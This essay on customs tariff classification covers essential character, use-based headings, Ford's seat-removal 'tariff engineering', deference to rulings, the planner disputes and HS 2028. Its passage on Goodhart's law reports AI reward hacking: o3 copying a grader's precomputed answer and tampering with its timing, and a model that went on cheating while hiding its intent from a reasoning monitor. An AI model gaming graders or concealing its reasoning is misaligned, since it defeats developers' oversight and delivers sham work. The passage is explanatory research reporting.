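The government appealed and lost. In *Home Depot U.S.A., Inc. v. United States*, Mayer (2007) compared a fixture's frame to the metal beams in an office building, which hold the building up but do not necessarily give it its essential character. Mayer also wrote that a court must consider many factors, not only those in the Explanatory Notes.

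The comparison also shows a problem with the European removal test. An office building would collapse without its beams, so the test would treat them as essential, even though they do little to distinguish an office building from a warehouse. The trial court's definition also gives conflicting answers for the beams, because it describes essential character both as what is "indispensable to the structure, core or condition of the article" and as the attribute that distinguishes what the article is.

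US Customs and Border Protection then turned the individual decisions into general guidance. Under its *Guidance on the Classification of Decorative Light Fixtures* (2008), a ceiling light with a standard metal fitter and a shade is classified by the material of the shade. Hanging lights and wall lights generally count as non-metal, but a fixture counts as metal if the metal is "highly stylized" or visually the most prominent part, and has the greatest visual appeal. Appearance therefore became the main consideration in difficult cases, even though the courts had rejected a test based on visible surface. The guidance includes pictures, which probably help officers more than the word "stylized" does.

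### Can a reviewer check the answer?

Because the list of factors is open and no rule says how much each one counts, a judge could choose a result first and then find factors to justify it. *Sportex* gives this complaint some support, since the weight of the materials favoured carbon fibre but the property that the judges selected favoured resin. In a 1976 decision that Ridgway cites, an American court had already conceded that identifying essential character is not an exact science.

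The best reply is that the test makes officials and judges state facts that others can check. When Customs merely announced that the figure gave the X-Men projectors their character, Ridgway did not accept it. A later ruling on lights for ceiling fans, US Customs and Border Protection's *Application for Further Review of Protest*, records that the glass shade weighed 2.25 pounds and the metal fitter 0.60 pounds, and gives the dimensions of both.

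However, measuring a component's weight does not settle how much that weight should count relative to appearance or use. The appeals court in *Home Depot* reviewed the classifications only for clear error, so it did not weigh the factors afresh. For some of the fixtures, it might also have upheld a trial judge who balanced the same facts differently. The reply is therefore convincing for a product like Jumpsie, where bulk, weight, value and use all favoured the doll, but much less so where the factors conflict.

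Home Depot's test of visible surface and the government's test of structure were both simpler to check than the court's weighing of evidence, but they gave opposite answers for a large glass shade on a metal frame. Even if the court had wanted a simpler test, it would still have needed a reason to choose between them.

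## Which features may count, and what if importers design products around them?

A classifier weighing the glass in a lamp against the metal can see both, but a product's purpose and what buyers will do with it are harder to see at a port. European and American law treat evidence of purpose and use differently, and the difference matters most when an importer has designed the product with the tariff in mind.

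### What an officer can check at the border

In the European Union, classification generally depends on the objective characteristics and properties of the goods, as the headings and legal notes define them. The Court of Justice justifies this on grounds of legal certainty and ease of verification, for example in *Lohmann* (2002), a case about wrist, elbow and knee supports. A customs officer can weigh a product, count its sockets or send a sample to a laboratory, but can't easily find out what the importer intended or follow each crate to its buyer. Measurable properties also let an importer work out the duty before ordering the goods.

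Intended use can still count, but only if it is inherent in the product and an officer can tell this from the product's objective characteristics. In *Stryker* (2017), Dutch officials had reclassified certain bone screws from medical articles to parts of general use. The court restored them to the category of orthopaedic appliances because their finish and high precision distinguished them from ordinary screws, so an officer could infer their purpose from the screws themselves.

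A product's main use must be the one the heading names, but the product can have other uses. The all-terrain vehicles in *Kawasaki* (2016) had a towing hitch and could push at least twice their own weight. They could count as tractors even though people might also ride them for fun.

Some purposes are much harder to see in the product itself. In *TDK-Lambda* (2019), the goods were power supplies, which were duty-free if they were "of a kind used with" computers or telecommunications equipment and otherwise subject to a 3.3% duty. Compatibility with such equipment is easy to test, but the court held that it was not enough. The power supplies had to be intended mainly for use with that equipment. Yet a unit that runs a computer may run a laboratory instrument equally well, and examining it may not show which use the maker intended. In a 2011 case about television set-top boxes with hard disks,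 the court had told classifiers to consider which function consumers would regard as the main one, which is also hard to establish by examining the product.

### American headings that depend on use

When an American tariff heading names an article, the article's use doesn't normally affect its classification, so Zeiss's surgical microscope was classified as a microscope. Other American headings explicitly depend on use, in one of two ways.

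Under an actual-use heading, classification depends on how the particular shipment is used. A customs notice in the Federal Register (1996) gives three conditions: the importer must intend the use at the time of importation, someone must then use the goods that way, and the importer must prove it within three years.

Under a principal-use heading, the classifier identifies the leading use of the import's whole class of goods in the United States at about the time of importation. Someone who keeps paintbrushes in a jam jar therefore doesn't affect the classification of jam jars. To identify the class, courts look for goods that are "commercially fungible" with the import (roughly, interchangeable in trade). They compare the goods using seven factors from *United States v. Carborundum Co.* (1976).

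Restani (2020), in *In Zone Brands, Inc. v. United States*, applied all seven to bottle caps shaped like cartoon characters. Good2Grow sold children's juice in bottles topped with the head of Iron Man, SpongeBob or another character, fixed to a spill-proof spout. The toppers were duty-free if they were toys, and subject to a 5.3% duty if they were plastic closures.

| Carborundum factor | Evidence about the toppers | Conclusion |
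|---|---|---|
| Use in the same manner as the class | Some children played with them or collected them, but people bought them first for their practical function | Not toys |
| Physical characteristics | They passed a choking test for toys, but the heads did not move and the spout was in plain view | Not toys |
| Economic practicality | They cost far more than ordinary caps, but they increased sales of juice | Not toys |
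| Buyers' expectations | A consultant found that consumers saw both a toy and a drink, while the company advertised a healthy drink and a reusable top | Not toys |
| Channels of trade | Grocers and convenience stores sold them, and so had some toy shops | Neither |
| Environment of sale | Shops put them at children's eye level, but usually near other drinks | Not toys |
| Recognition in the trade | Licences called them "toyetic", while drinks magazines featured them | Not toys |

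Restani wrote that "collectability does not a toy make," since people also collect stamps, coins and spoons. She found that the amusement was incidental to the toppers' practical purpose and classified them as closures.

The count of six factors to none is weaker evidence than it appears, because the factors are not independent. Buyers' expectations, the environment of sale and recognition in the trade all largely reflected the fact that Good2Grow sold the toppers on bottles of juice. The list is more useful for making sure that nobody overlooks a kind of evidence than for counting how many factors favor each side.

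Restani had applied the same factors in 1992 to Kraft's bear-shaped jam jars. According to Rabinovitch, Restani found that the jam or jelly was worth more than the jar and that Kraft did not sell the jars empty. She also found that the mould seam and the fitting for the lid made the jars unsuitable for preserving food at home, and that the bear shape was meant to attract shoppers, like the bottle for Mrs. Butterworth's pancake syrup. The jars therefore counted as ordinary food packaging, not household glassware.

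In both cases, the product's attractive shape did not change its category. This helped Kraft, which wanted its bears treated as jars, but hurt Good2Grow, which wanted its characters treated as toys.

Shape can matter, though. In *Minnetonka* (2000), the Court of International Trade had accepted that bubble bath bottles shaped like children's characters were toys. Restani distinguished them from the juice toppers because each bottle was a full figure, its head was a cosmetic cover over an ordinary screw cap, and it was a poor buy as bubble bath. She left open whether the bottles would still count as toys under the current legal notes. Even so, a company that wanted its packaging to enter as toys could use the two opinions to decide how to design it.

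### Sugar, pearls and gunstocks

Customs lawyers call this kind of planning tariff engineering, and American courts have long allowed it. Barnett (2017), in *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*, traced the doctrine to *Merritt v. Welsh* (1881), a Supreme Court case about sugar. Light-coloured sugar carried a higher duty than dark, so a manufacturer darkened its sugar with molasses. The Court held that this was not fraud "so long as no deception is practised" and customs officers could freely examine the goods. In 1891 the Court also let a manufacturer put 6% cotton into woollen cloth to avoid the duty on pure wool.

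A related rule requires customs to classify goods in their condition as imported. In *United States v. Citroen* (1912), thirty-seven pearls arrived from France loose, in five lots. Their eventual owner had already worn them as a necklace, and had them strung again after delivery. Customs charged the duty on pearls "set or strung". The Supreme Court held that this duty did not apply because the pearls were loose when they crossed the border, regardless of the earlier and later stringing. The rule keeps duties uniform. Without it, two importers could owe different duties on identical pearls because they planned to use them differently.

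The limit is what the Court called "disguise or artifice", such as hiding good tobacco inside a bale of poor tobacco and declaring the whole bale as poor. Two shotgun cases show how small the difference can be between what is allowed and what is not. In 1892, the Supreme Court allowed an importer to enter gunstocks as parts even though another importer was bringing in the barrels to complete them. Five years later, an appeals court treated stocks and barrels as whole guns because they had come on the same ship for the same importer.

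Customs officials developed a broader test, which they call commercial reality, in which they check whether anyone sells the article in the condition in which it arrives. For example, they classified some overalls as shorts because the buyer would remove the bib and throw it away. They classified a body suit whose lower part hung by a single yarn as two garments.

Courts had not clearly endorsed that test. They came closest in a dispute over sugar syrup that Heartland By-Products imported with added molasses. The molasses raised non-sugar solids above 6% of the dissolved solids, which kept the syrup outside an import quota, and Heartland removed the molasses after importation. Customs first approved this, then reversed its decision after the American sugar industry petitioned against it. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the reversal, but it did so by deferring to Customs' view that molasses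 was a "foreign substance" under the tariff. Only Judge Friedman went further, calling the syrup "a fictitious product". The majority did not decide whether an importer may add something merely to take it out again.

### The vans with temporary seats

That question arose again with Ford's Transit Connect. When Europe raised its duty on American chicken in the 1960s, the United States responded with a 25% duty on trucks, still called the chicken tax. The duty on passenger vehicles is 2.5%.

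Ford began importing Transit Connects from Turkey in 2009, each built to order. Even when a customer ordered a cargo van, the factory fitted a second row of seats, and Ford declared the van as a passenger vehicle. After the van cleared customs but before it left the port, a contractor unbolted the seats and seat belts, covered the footwell with a steel panel and laid a cargo mat. On some vans the contractor also replaced the windows in the sliding doors with solid panels. The seats were recycled or discarded.

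For example, the duty on a $20,000 van would be $5,000 at a 25% rate and $500 at a 2.5% rate, so fitting a seat and later removing it saved money if the work and the seat together cost less than $4,500. Ford made its seats cheaper over two redesigns. It dropped the headrests, the mechanism for locking the folded seat against the front row, and four of the seven wires supporting the seatback, and it switched to a cheaper cover that didn't match the front seats.

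Customs was slow to notice, processing 477 entries of Transit Connects as passenger vehicles between March 2010 and November 2012. It did not review 446 of them, and no specialist physically inspected the goods in the other 31. In the winter of 2011–12, specialists in Baltimore reviewed one entry as part of a trainee's exercise, and one of them noticed that the passenger version seemed to have a rear seat and the cargo version did not. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *HQ H220856* (2013), the ruling that followed, classified the vans as cargo vehicles. Officials found that it took less than a minute to remove the seats and under five minutes to cover the exposed anchor points.

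Ford sued over a single shipment and won in 2017. The passenger heading covers vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". Judge Barnett applied the test under which the Nissan Pathfinder had been classified as a passenger vehicle, which considers both a vehicle's structure and its fittings. The van had the chassis of the Ford Focus, a passenger car, and no barrier behind the front seats. Its rear seat had belts for each passenger and could hold a child seat. It was "still a seat, albeit a cheaper and, perhaps, less attractive one". Barnett held that Ford's plan to remove the seat was immaterial and that Ford had disguised nothing, since the seat was in the van.

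Barnett also rejected Friedman's approach in the sugar case. Barnett argued that officials would administer the law more slowly and less uniformly if they had to decide whether each manufacturing step was genuine. The Supreme Court had warned in 1881 that "uncertainty and ambiguity are the bane of commerce".

Ford lost on appeal, so the duty was 25%. Wallach (2019), in *Ford Motor Company v. United States*, agreed that the passenger heading named an article, but held that the words "principally designed" made intended use relevant. The van's structure favoured Ford, but the rear fittings and the evidence of use did not. Before customers ordered the vans, Ford had hired a contractor to remove all the rear seats. Its brochures advertised these models as cargo vans, and its own research had found that the Transit Connect had "little appeal as a personal use vehicle".

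Wallach argued that this followed the rule that goods are classified as imported, because Ford had formed its design goals before importation. The distinction is thin, because the relevant goal was to make the vans easy to convert after importation, and Wallach also counted the conversion itself as evidence of use.

The holding depends on the words "principally designed", so it doesn't obviously apply to a heading that refers only to colour or weight, and the manufacturer of the dark sugar might well win again today. Wallach called the seats "sham rear seats", but wrote in a footnote that the court did not need to decide the government's theory of disguise or artifice. Even so, people often remember the decision as a ruling against tariff engineering, and Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay 365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024) reports that the appeals court found the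 seats to be an "artifice".

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) and the National Association of Manufacturers supported a rehearing, arguing that the decision upset settled principles and made duties uncertain. The appeals court refused to rehear the case in October 2019, and the Supreme Court later declined to review it.

In March 2024, Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the dispute, seven years after a federal judge had upheld the classification at its centre. About $183.5 million was for lost duties and over $181 million was for penalties, according to Trade Law Daily. The settlement covered hundreds of thousands of vehicles and separate allegations that Ford had understated the value of some of them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*. Ford did not admit liability, and no court had found it liable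 for a violation. It also agreed to ask Customs in advance how to classify certain vehicles it starts importing over the next five years.

### Easy to check, easy to game

The two courts disagreed about which of the undisputed facts about the van could count, and each choice has a drawback.

A rear seat is a convenient sign of a passenger vehicle because an officer can see it through the window and most vehicles that have one carry passengers. But once a large tax depends on the seat, a manufacturer has a reason to fit seats that nobody will sit in, and the sign becomes less reliable. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control.

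The incentive is simple to write down. If $V$ is the value of the product, $t_1$ and $t_0$ are the higher and lower duty rates, and $c$ is the cost of adding a feature and later undoing it, then gaming the test pays whenever

$$c < (t_1 - t_0)V$$

This condition doesn't depend on how easy the feature is to check, so some features can be both easy to check and hard to game. In a 2010 European case, an importer had declared 15 consignments of Chinese garlic as dried. The Court of Justice held that garlic counts as dried only if the process has removed all or almost all of its moisture and changed it irreversibly. A laboratory can measure moisture about as easily as an officer can see a seat. But garlic that passes the test is dried, so the importer can't sell it as fresh.

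Some categories lack a feature that is hard to design around. Ford's finished cargo vans still had permanent anchor points for seats, with the holes plugged, even though the Explanatory Notes mention such anchor points for passenger vehicles and they sound harder to manipulate than the seats themselves.

Evidence of use and purpose is usually more expensive to fake. If Ford had advertised its cargo vans as family cars to satisfy Customs, it would have lost sales to the florists and delivery firms that wanted cargo vans. But such evidence takes time to gather, and importers cannot always predict how a judge will weigh it. In a recent dispute over the Comfy, which resembles both a blanket and a hooded sweatshirt, the Court of International Trade could not decide the case on written submissions alone and ordered a trial, partly to hear evidence on the use factors.

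AI developers face the same choice when they train or test a system with an automated grader. The grader checks something measurable, such as whether a program passes its tests, and the system may find a way to satisfy the grader without doing what the developers wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. In one example from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program instead looked up the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and interfered with the grader's timing. Højmark and colleagues tested copies of o3 from different points in training and found that later copies followed the grader's preferences more closely than earlier ones, which suggests that training can strengthen this tendency.

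The old defence of tariff engineering does not apply to these systems. A tariff is a public law, and courts have told manufacturers that they may design their goods to suit it, but someone who asks for a faster program has not agreed to accept one that tampers with the clock used to time it. The officials' test of commercial reality fits better, because a program that only copies the grader's answer has no use except to be submitted to the grader.

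Looking at purpose helps with AI systems too, up to a point. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives overseers something like Ford's internal documents. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by making a program exit before all its tests had run. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught the two most common cheats 95% of the time, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalized the model in training whenever its reasoning showed that it intended to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

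Evidence of purpose is therefore also subject to Goodhart's law once a reward or a duty depends on it. Much of the evidence against Ford came from its own brochures, market research and contract for removing the seats. A carmaker planning a similar van today can read the 2019 opinion before deciding what to put in writing.

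## Who settles hard cases, and when are the categories themselves changed?

Any importer can ask US Customs and Border Protection in advance how to classify a product, as Ford agreed in 2024 to do for certain vehicles. The importer describes the product in writing, often with a sample, and the agency replies with a binding ruling that officers at every port must apply to the goods described. Specialists in New York write most of the rulings, usually within about 30 days, and headquarters handles the harder cases.

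The agency publishes its rulings in CROSS, the free online database that Smiszek searched for uses of GRI 4. Other importers can look there for rulings on products like their own, but under the customs regulations they should not rely on a ruling about somebody else's goods.

Customs can modify or revoke a ruling, but once the ruling has been in force for 60 days, the customs statute requires the agency to publish the proposed change and allow at least 30 days for comments. The new decision takes effect 60 days after its own publication, so an importer who has priced goods under the old ruling gets at least 90 days' warning.

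Someone who disagrees with Customs can import the goods, protest the duty and sue in the Court of International Trade, which considers the classification afresh. The judge presumes that Customs was right, so the importer has to show an error.

### A heading that neither side proposed

In the Federal Circuit's *Jarvis Clark Co. v. United States* (1984), Judge Wisdom considered what a court should do when the importer and Customs may both be wrong. The goods were tippler hoppers, small mining cars that carry ore and waste along narrow rails, imported from South Africa. Customs classified them as railway rolling stock, which carried a duty of 18%. Jarvis Clark wanted them classified with excavating and extracting machinery, which carried a duty of 4.4% or 4.7%, depending on the date.

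The trial court rejected the importer's heading because the cars only carry away what other machines have dug. It then ruled for the government without checking whether the cars were rolling stock. It was following an old rule that required an importer to prove both that Customs was wrong and that its own alternative was right. A court could therefore uphold a classification that the importer had shown to be mistaken.

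Wisdom held that a 1980 statute had changed this by letting the trade court order a retrial or send a case back to Customs. The court no longer had to leave the classification undecided, and its duty was "to find the correct result". He thought hardly anyone would describe a tippler hopper as a railway car. The machinery heading was better but might also be wrong, so he told the trial court it could consider a residual category for vehicles without engines, which the importer had not raised at trial.

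He reasoned partly that if a court only rejects the importer's heading, the next importer of mining cars still won't know where they belong. But a judge who must find the right heading may pick one that neither side proposed, and so may have heard little argument against it. Something like this happened in a recent dispute over planners, which also shows how much weight a court gives to a customs ruling.

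### Is a day planner a diary?

The planner dispute involved Mead, a company that imported day planners in ring binders. Customs had let them in duty-free for several years under a residual subheading for stationery. In 1993 it ruled that they were bound diaries, which carried a 4% duty.

The Supreme Court took the case to consider how far courts should defer to such a ruling, and decided it in 2001. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they preferred another. The Court held that tariff classification rulings did not qualify for this deference. Forty-six customs offices were issuing more than 10,000 of them a year, and a ruling did not bind anyone outside the transaction.

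The rulings still deserved some respect. Beline, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Is Trade Special?*, explain that the Court applied an older standard from *Skidmore*, a 1944 case. Under that standard, a ruling's weight depends on how thorough and well reasoned it is, whether it agrees with the agency's other statements, and anything else that makes it persuasive. In effect, the weight comes mainly from the ruling's reasons, with some added for experience and consistency.

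The credit can help Customs win. In the Heartland sugar case, the appeals court used this standard when it accepted Customs' view that the added molasses was a foreign substance. In the planners case, however, the Federal Circuit found the ruling unpersuasive in 2002 and held that a diary is "retrospective, not prospective". People write in a diary about what has happened, but Mead's planners had a few lines a day for what was coming, so they went back to the residual subheading.

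In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. This changed little for classification rulings, because *Mead* had already denied them *Chevron* deference. Beline and colleagues conclude that this part of *Mead* remains good law.

Customs regulations could lose more deference. In 1999 the Supreme Court told the trade court to give them *Chevron* deference, but Trade Law Daily's *Supreme Court Axes Chevron Deference Trade Bar Anticipates Litigation Upheaval* (2024) reports one lawyer's view that *Loper Bright* effectively overturned that decision. Another lawyer told the same publication that *Skidmore* deference is "pretty rarely meaningful".

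To measure how often the trade court had relied on *Chevron*, Beline and colleagues searched about ten years of its decisions, 1,764 in all, for discussions of the doctrine's second step, at which a court can defer to the agency. Of the 106 they found, the court deferred in 40, found the statute clear in 20 and refused to defer in two. In the other 44, the doctrine did not affect the result. So when the court reached the second step, it nearly always deferred. But the survey does not separate classification disputes from other cases, and both refusals concerned duties on unfairly priced or subsidized imports.

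### Blue Sky's planners

In December 2020 the company Blue Sky imported spiral-bound planners and declared them as calendars, which are duty-free. It had done so "for over 20 years", according to Trade Law Daily's *Weekly/Monthly Planners Are Diaries, Not Calendars, US Tells CAFC* (2024). Customs reclassified them under the same residual stationery subheading as Mead's planners. That classification had favoured Mead, but it was now expensive because stationery was subject to additional tariffs.

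Judge Restani rejected both classifications in 2024 and classified the planners as diaries. She relied on the Oxford English Dictionary, under which a diary can be for future engagements as well as past events. She knew about the definition in *Mead* but thought she could set it aside, partly because Mead's planners had not been bound.

The Federal Circuit reversed the trade court in *Blue Sky the Color of Imagination, LLC v. US* (2025). Judge Chen distinguished two steps in classification. A court first decides what a tariff term means, which is a question of law, and then decides whether the product fits that meaning, which is a question of fact. A higher court's answer to the legal question binds lower courts in every later case. *Mead* had defined "diary" at the first step, so differences between the two companies' planners could not change the definition, and the trade court could not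 correct it even if the earlier judges had overlooked something.

Restani decided the case again in the Court of International Trade's *Blue Sky the Color of Imagination, LLC v. United States* (2026). More than two-thirds of the planners' pages were weekly spreads with eight to eleven lines for each day. She held that the planners were not calendars, because the printed dates mainly organized the user's notes, and were not diaries, because people used them for future appointments. She put them in the stationery heading, probably in the residual subheading that Customs had originally chosen. Although *Jarvis Clark* requires the court to find the correct result, she did not have to settle the exact subheading, because the likely alternative carried the same duty and federal courts do not decide questions that make no difference to the parties.

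Blue Sky had found a July 2025 customs ruling that classified another company's weekly organizers as calendars, with a layout it called "virtually identical". Restani gave the ruling no weight because it contained no explanation. She took the test from *Mead*, and neither *Blue Sky* opinion cites *Loper Bright*. This is what one would expect if *Loper Bright*, decided in 2024, had little effect on classification rulings, though one dispute can't establish a trend.

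The dispute also shows that a court can bind later cases to a definition that doesn't match how people use the word. In a footnote, Restani listed products whose sellers use "diary", "planner" and "calendar" interchangeably, including a 2026 diary published for federal judges. A blank diary for the coming year is presumably meant for future events. American customs law must nevertheless treat a diary as a record of the past unless a larger panel of the appeals court or the Supreme Court overturns that definition, or the tariff changes.

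### What the official commentary can do

Both courts in *Blue Sky* also considered the Explanatory Notes, whose note on calendars excludes "so-called engagement calendars". Blue Sky objected that the heading covers calendars "of any kind", so the note could not exclude some of them. Restani agreed that a note may not narrow a heading, but she used this one to work out what "calendar" meant. The difference between clarifying a word and narrowing it is fairly small here, and someone who already thought that engagement calendars were calendars would see only narrowing.

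The Court of Justice of the European Union treats the notes in much the same way, calling them an important aid without binding force. In a 2014 case about petroleum oil, it held that classifiers must disregard a note that contradicts the headings or legal notes.

The European Commission also writes notes. In 1998 the court considered the Commission's criteria for vintage cars, in a case about a 1956 Mercedes. If a car was in its original state, at least 30 years old and out of production, customs could presume that it was of historical interest. But officials could rebut the presumption by showing that the car did not illustrate any significant step in the development of cars. This is a sensible use of a commentary, since it gives officers a quick answer for most old cars and still lets them exclude those that have no historical interest.

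### European rulings and regulations

An importer in the European Union can apply to a national customs authority for binding tariff information, the European form of a binding ruling. The ruling is normally valid throughout the Union for three years, but it gives rights only to the company that holds it and only for the goods it describes. In a 2005 case, a Dutch importer of terminal tractors cited a Finnish decision that gave another company's similar vehicle the classification the importer wanted. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Finnish decision gave the importer no rights.

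A single application may cover several products if their differences don't affect their classification. In 2010 the court applied this rule to a request about liquid crystal displays. The rule is slightly circular, because an official must already know much about how the displays should be classified before deciding whether they may share an application.

If a product keeps causing disputes, the European Commission can work with customs experts from the member states to adopt a classification regulation. The regulation applies to everyone who imports the same product, unlike a ruling for one company. Customs authorities and courts also apply it by analogy to sufficiently similar products, so they must decide how similar is enough.

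Two cases show what the judges look for. In *Kamino* (2009), the court refused to extend a regulation classifying certain plasma monitors to LCD monitors. Both kinds could show pictures from computers and other sources, but they differed in technology, size and resolution. In *LEK* (2016), the court did reason by analogy from earlier regulations. The goods had the same active ingredient as products in those regulations and differed only in the concentration of micro-organisms and the inactive ingredients. The active ingredient mattered to the classification in *LEK*, whereas being able to show pictures from several sources was not enough by itself to classify the monitors.

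The regulations cannot change the headings. A 2014 regulation put certain high-speed cameras outside the subheading for cameras that record images, because they lost the images in their internal memory when switched off. In *Vision Research* (2018), the court held that storing images temporarily counts as recording them. The Commission had narrowed the subheading instead of interpreting it, so the regulation was invalid as applied to such cameras.

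Publishing a decision doesn't ensure that anyone applies it. A regulation that took effect in July 1997 classified Vietnamese rice paper under a different subheading from the one a Dutch importer was using. The importer kept using the same subheading, and Dutch customs officials kept accepting its declarations until March 1998, when they noticed the mistake. In 2000 they told the importer they intended to collect the unpaid duty for part of that period.

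National courts can refer doubtful questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, as the Latvian judges did with the gas and the fishing cable. The Court's answers guide courts in every member state.

### The committee in Brussels

A disagreement between, say, the United States and the European Union goes to the Harmonized System Committee, since neither the Federal Circuit nor the Court of Justice can settle it. The committee is made up of the countries that have joined the HS convention and meets at the WCO, usually twice a year.

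The WCO's *HSC Provisionally Adopts the Recommendation for HS 2028 Amendments at 75th Session* (2025) reports that the March 2025 session produced 66 classification decisions and 14 new Classification Opinions, which are short published statements of where a product belongs. The committee also classified 441 pharmaceutical substances from World Health Organization lists. Freight News' *Harmonized System Committee concludes its 76th session with remarkable outcomes* reports that the September session made 40 more decisions, created 21 opinions and deleted two old ones. The two sessions made 106 classification decisions for the whole world that year, about one for every hundred rulings that American customs offices alone were issuing annually when *Mead* was decided. The committee can therefore handle only a small share of disputes.

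The opinions are not binding either, but they are hard to set aside. In 1971 an importer brought a xerographic duplicator, an early office copier, into the Netherlands. Customs classified it as a photographic camera, with a 14% duty, in line with a 1965 opinion from the WCO's predecessor. The importer wanted the 7% heading for other office machines, which Dutch customs had used until shortly before. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 1975 that an opinion reflecting the general practice of the member countries can be set aside only if it is incompatible with the heading's wording or goes manifestly beyond the issuing body's discretion. The court found xerography similar enough to photography for the opinion to stand.

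A copier fits poorly in the category of cameras, so a committee might understandably want to change the list instead of interpreting its words more broadly. The committee can do so, but it keeps changing the list separate from interpreting it.

### Today's text and tomorrow's

*Post* (1991), another European case, concerned a powder made by filtering whey to a protein content of 76.6%. One subheading covered whey and another "products consisting of natural milk constituents". Under the official commentary, whey could have some of its lactose removed, but this powder contained only about a fourteenth of the lactose in ordinary powdered whey. The court held that the powder had lost the essential characteristics of whey and belonged in the second subheading.

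The international committee had reached the same result for modified whey, but had also said it would be desirable to amend the list to put natural and modified whey under one subheading. The importer could cite that view in its favor. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the planned amendment was irrelevant to the meaning of the existing text.

The judges had reason to apply the existing text even though they knew which way the law was going. A proposed amendment can change or fail before it takes effect, and until then other importers have made their plans under the existing wording. The proposal was also weak evidence of what that wording meant, because the committee would have had no need to move modified whey if it had already counted as whey.

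The court has refused to apply later rules to earlier imports, even when those rules were presented as only clarifying the existing text. In 1985 a German company imported garments from Thailand as nightdresses. Customs later decided that they were dresses, which carried a higher duty. Regulations of 1989 limited nightdresses to garments meant exclusively for wear in bed, but the judges would not apply that limit to the 1985 shipment. In 1985 people could reasonably have understood the word to include garments meant essentially for bed, even if someone might also wear them elsewhere.

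Importers can also lose by this principle. The World Trade Organization's 2010 ruling on set-top boxes, in *EC–IT Products*, did not help a company that had imported internet television boxes into Denmark from 2007 to 2010, because the European Union's new regulation took effect on 1 July 2011 and did not cover earlier imports. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that boxes without a television tuner were subject to duty under the old wording.

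### HS 2028

The HS is normally reviewed in five-year cycles. According to the WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*, the latest review ran six years, from July 2019 to June 2025, because the pandemic had delayed discussions. The review produced 299 sets of amendments, which create six headings and 428 subheadings and delete five headings and 172 subheadings. Most of the changes are to subheadings, so the main structure of the list stays much the same.

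One new heading, 21.07, is for dietary supplements. A vitamin capsule can look like a medicine and be sold as one, but people take it to supplement their food, and the HS has had no separate heading for such goods. In *LEK*, the court classified products as food preparations even though they had beneficial effects on health and their maker presented and sold them as medicines. It added that a product can be a medicine under European health law without being one under the tariff, since the two laws have different purposes. The Australian vitamin case was also about the line between medicines and food. In the United States, Nutricia went to court over special foods for people with metabolic disorders and epilepsy, which Customs had classified as food preparations when they arrived in 2014 (Justia, *International Trade Opinion Summaries*).

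The WCO says the new heading and its legal notes resolve these long-standing difficulties. They will probably resolve many of them, because classifiers will no longer have to put supplements under headings meant for other products. But the new heading will border those for food and medicine, and makers of products near either border will have reason to argue about the notes. Nutricia's foods, which patients use under medical supervision, suggest how close to a border some products can be.

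Other changes have little to do with disputes. Vaccines for people and for animals, which now share heading 30.02 with other goods, will get headings of their own. PwC's *World Customs Organisation introduces changes in Harmonised System* (2026) counts 38 subheadings for human vaccines, divided by disease. Some are for products still in development, such as new tuberculosis vaccines, so that governments can track the trade as soon as it begins. A measles vaccine was already easy to classify as a vaccine, but governments wanted to know which vaccines were crossing borders, and the old category was too broad to show this.

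### How drones stopped being cameras

Drones had gone through a similar change in the previous edition. When small camera drones became popular in the 2010s, the HS had no heading for them. A quadcopter with a built-in camera combines an aircraft with a digital camera, and customs officials, including American ones, classified many of them as cameras, under heading 8525. This makes some sense if the rotors serve to lift the camera, as a printer cartridge's casing serves to deliver the ink. But it separated them from drones without cameras, which flew the same way but would be classified with aircraft or toys.

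HS 2022 gave unmanned aircraft their own heading, 8806. A legal note defines them as aircraft designed to fly without a pilot on board and expressly includes those with permanently built-in cameras. Officials no longer have to decide whether the camera or the aircraft gives such a drone its essential character. Most of the subheadings depend on maximum take-off weight, which is much easier to check.

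The note excludes flying toys designed solely for amusement, so there could still be disputes over whether anyone would use a cheap drone with a poor camera for anything but fun. The amendment removed the most common question but left this smaller one.

Classifying drones as cameras was useful in the meantime because it gave importers a code they could use to bring the goods in. If customs officials had tried to write a general definition of a drone when the first ones arrived, they would have had to guess which differences would matter later. By the time of the amendment, they had seen several years of products, including both small hobby drones and heavy commercial ones.

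### What the division of labour costs

In customs law, officials and judges decide a case under the existing text and publish the result, while the WCO's members change the text later for everyone at once. This protects importers from rules that did not exist when they shipped their goods. It also lets drafters consider neighbouring categories together, which a judge ruling on one product can't easily do. For HS 2028, the WCO is preparing tables that match the old codes with the new ones, and countries have two years to change their laws and computer systems.

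The separation between deciding cases and changing categories is never complete. When Restani decided that leggings were trousers, the trousers heading came to cover a product it had not clearly covered before, though nobody had amended its text. *Post* rules out a narrower kind of change, in which a judge abandons the best reading of the current text because a better text is coming.

A bad decision can also last a long time. The American definition of "diary" dates from 2002 and still stands despite a judge's attempt to improve it. Published decisions help with later cases only if they give reasons, and the 2025 ruling on weekly organizers gave none. Whether rulings are generally consistent is a separate, empirical question.

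The most obvious drawback of settling hard cases in court is delay. Blue Sky imported its planners in December 2020 and got its second trade court judgment in April 2026, more than five years later. Cyber Power Systems waited longer for a ruling on cables that, according to the Court of International Trade, entered Minneapolis in 2019. By the time the court ruled, Customs was arguing for a new classification. Moroses (2026), in *Cable Imports Won't Face Retroactive Duties, CIT Says*, reports that the court agreed with Customs about the heading but held that it was too late to charge extra duty on those goods.

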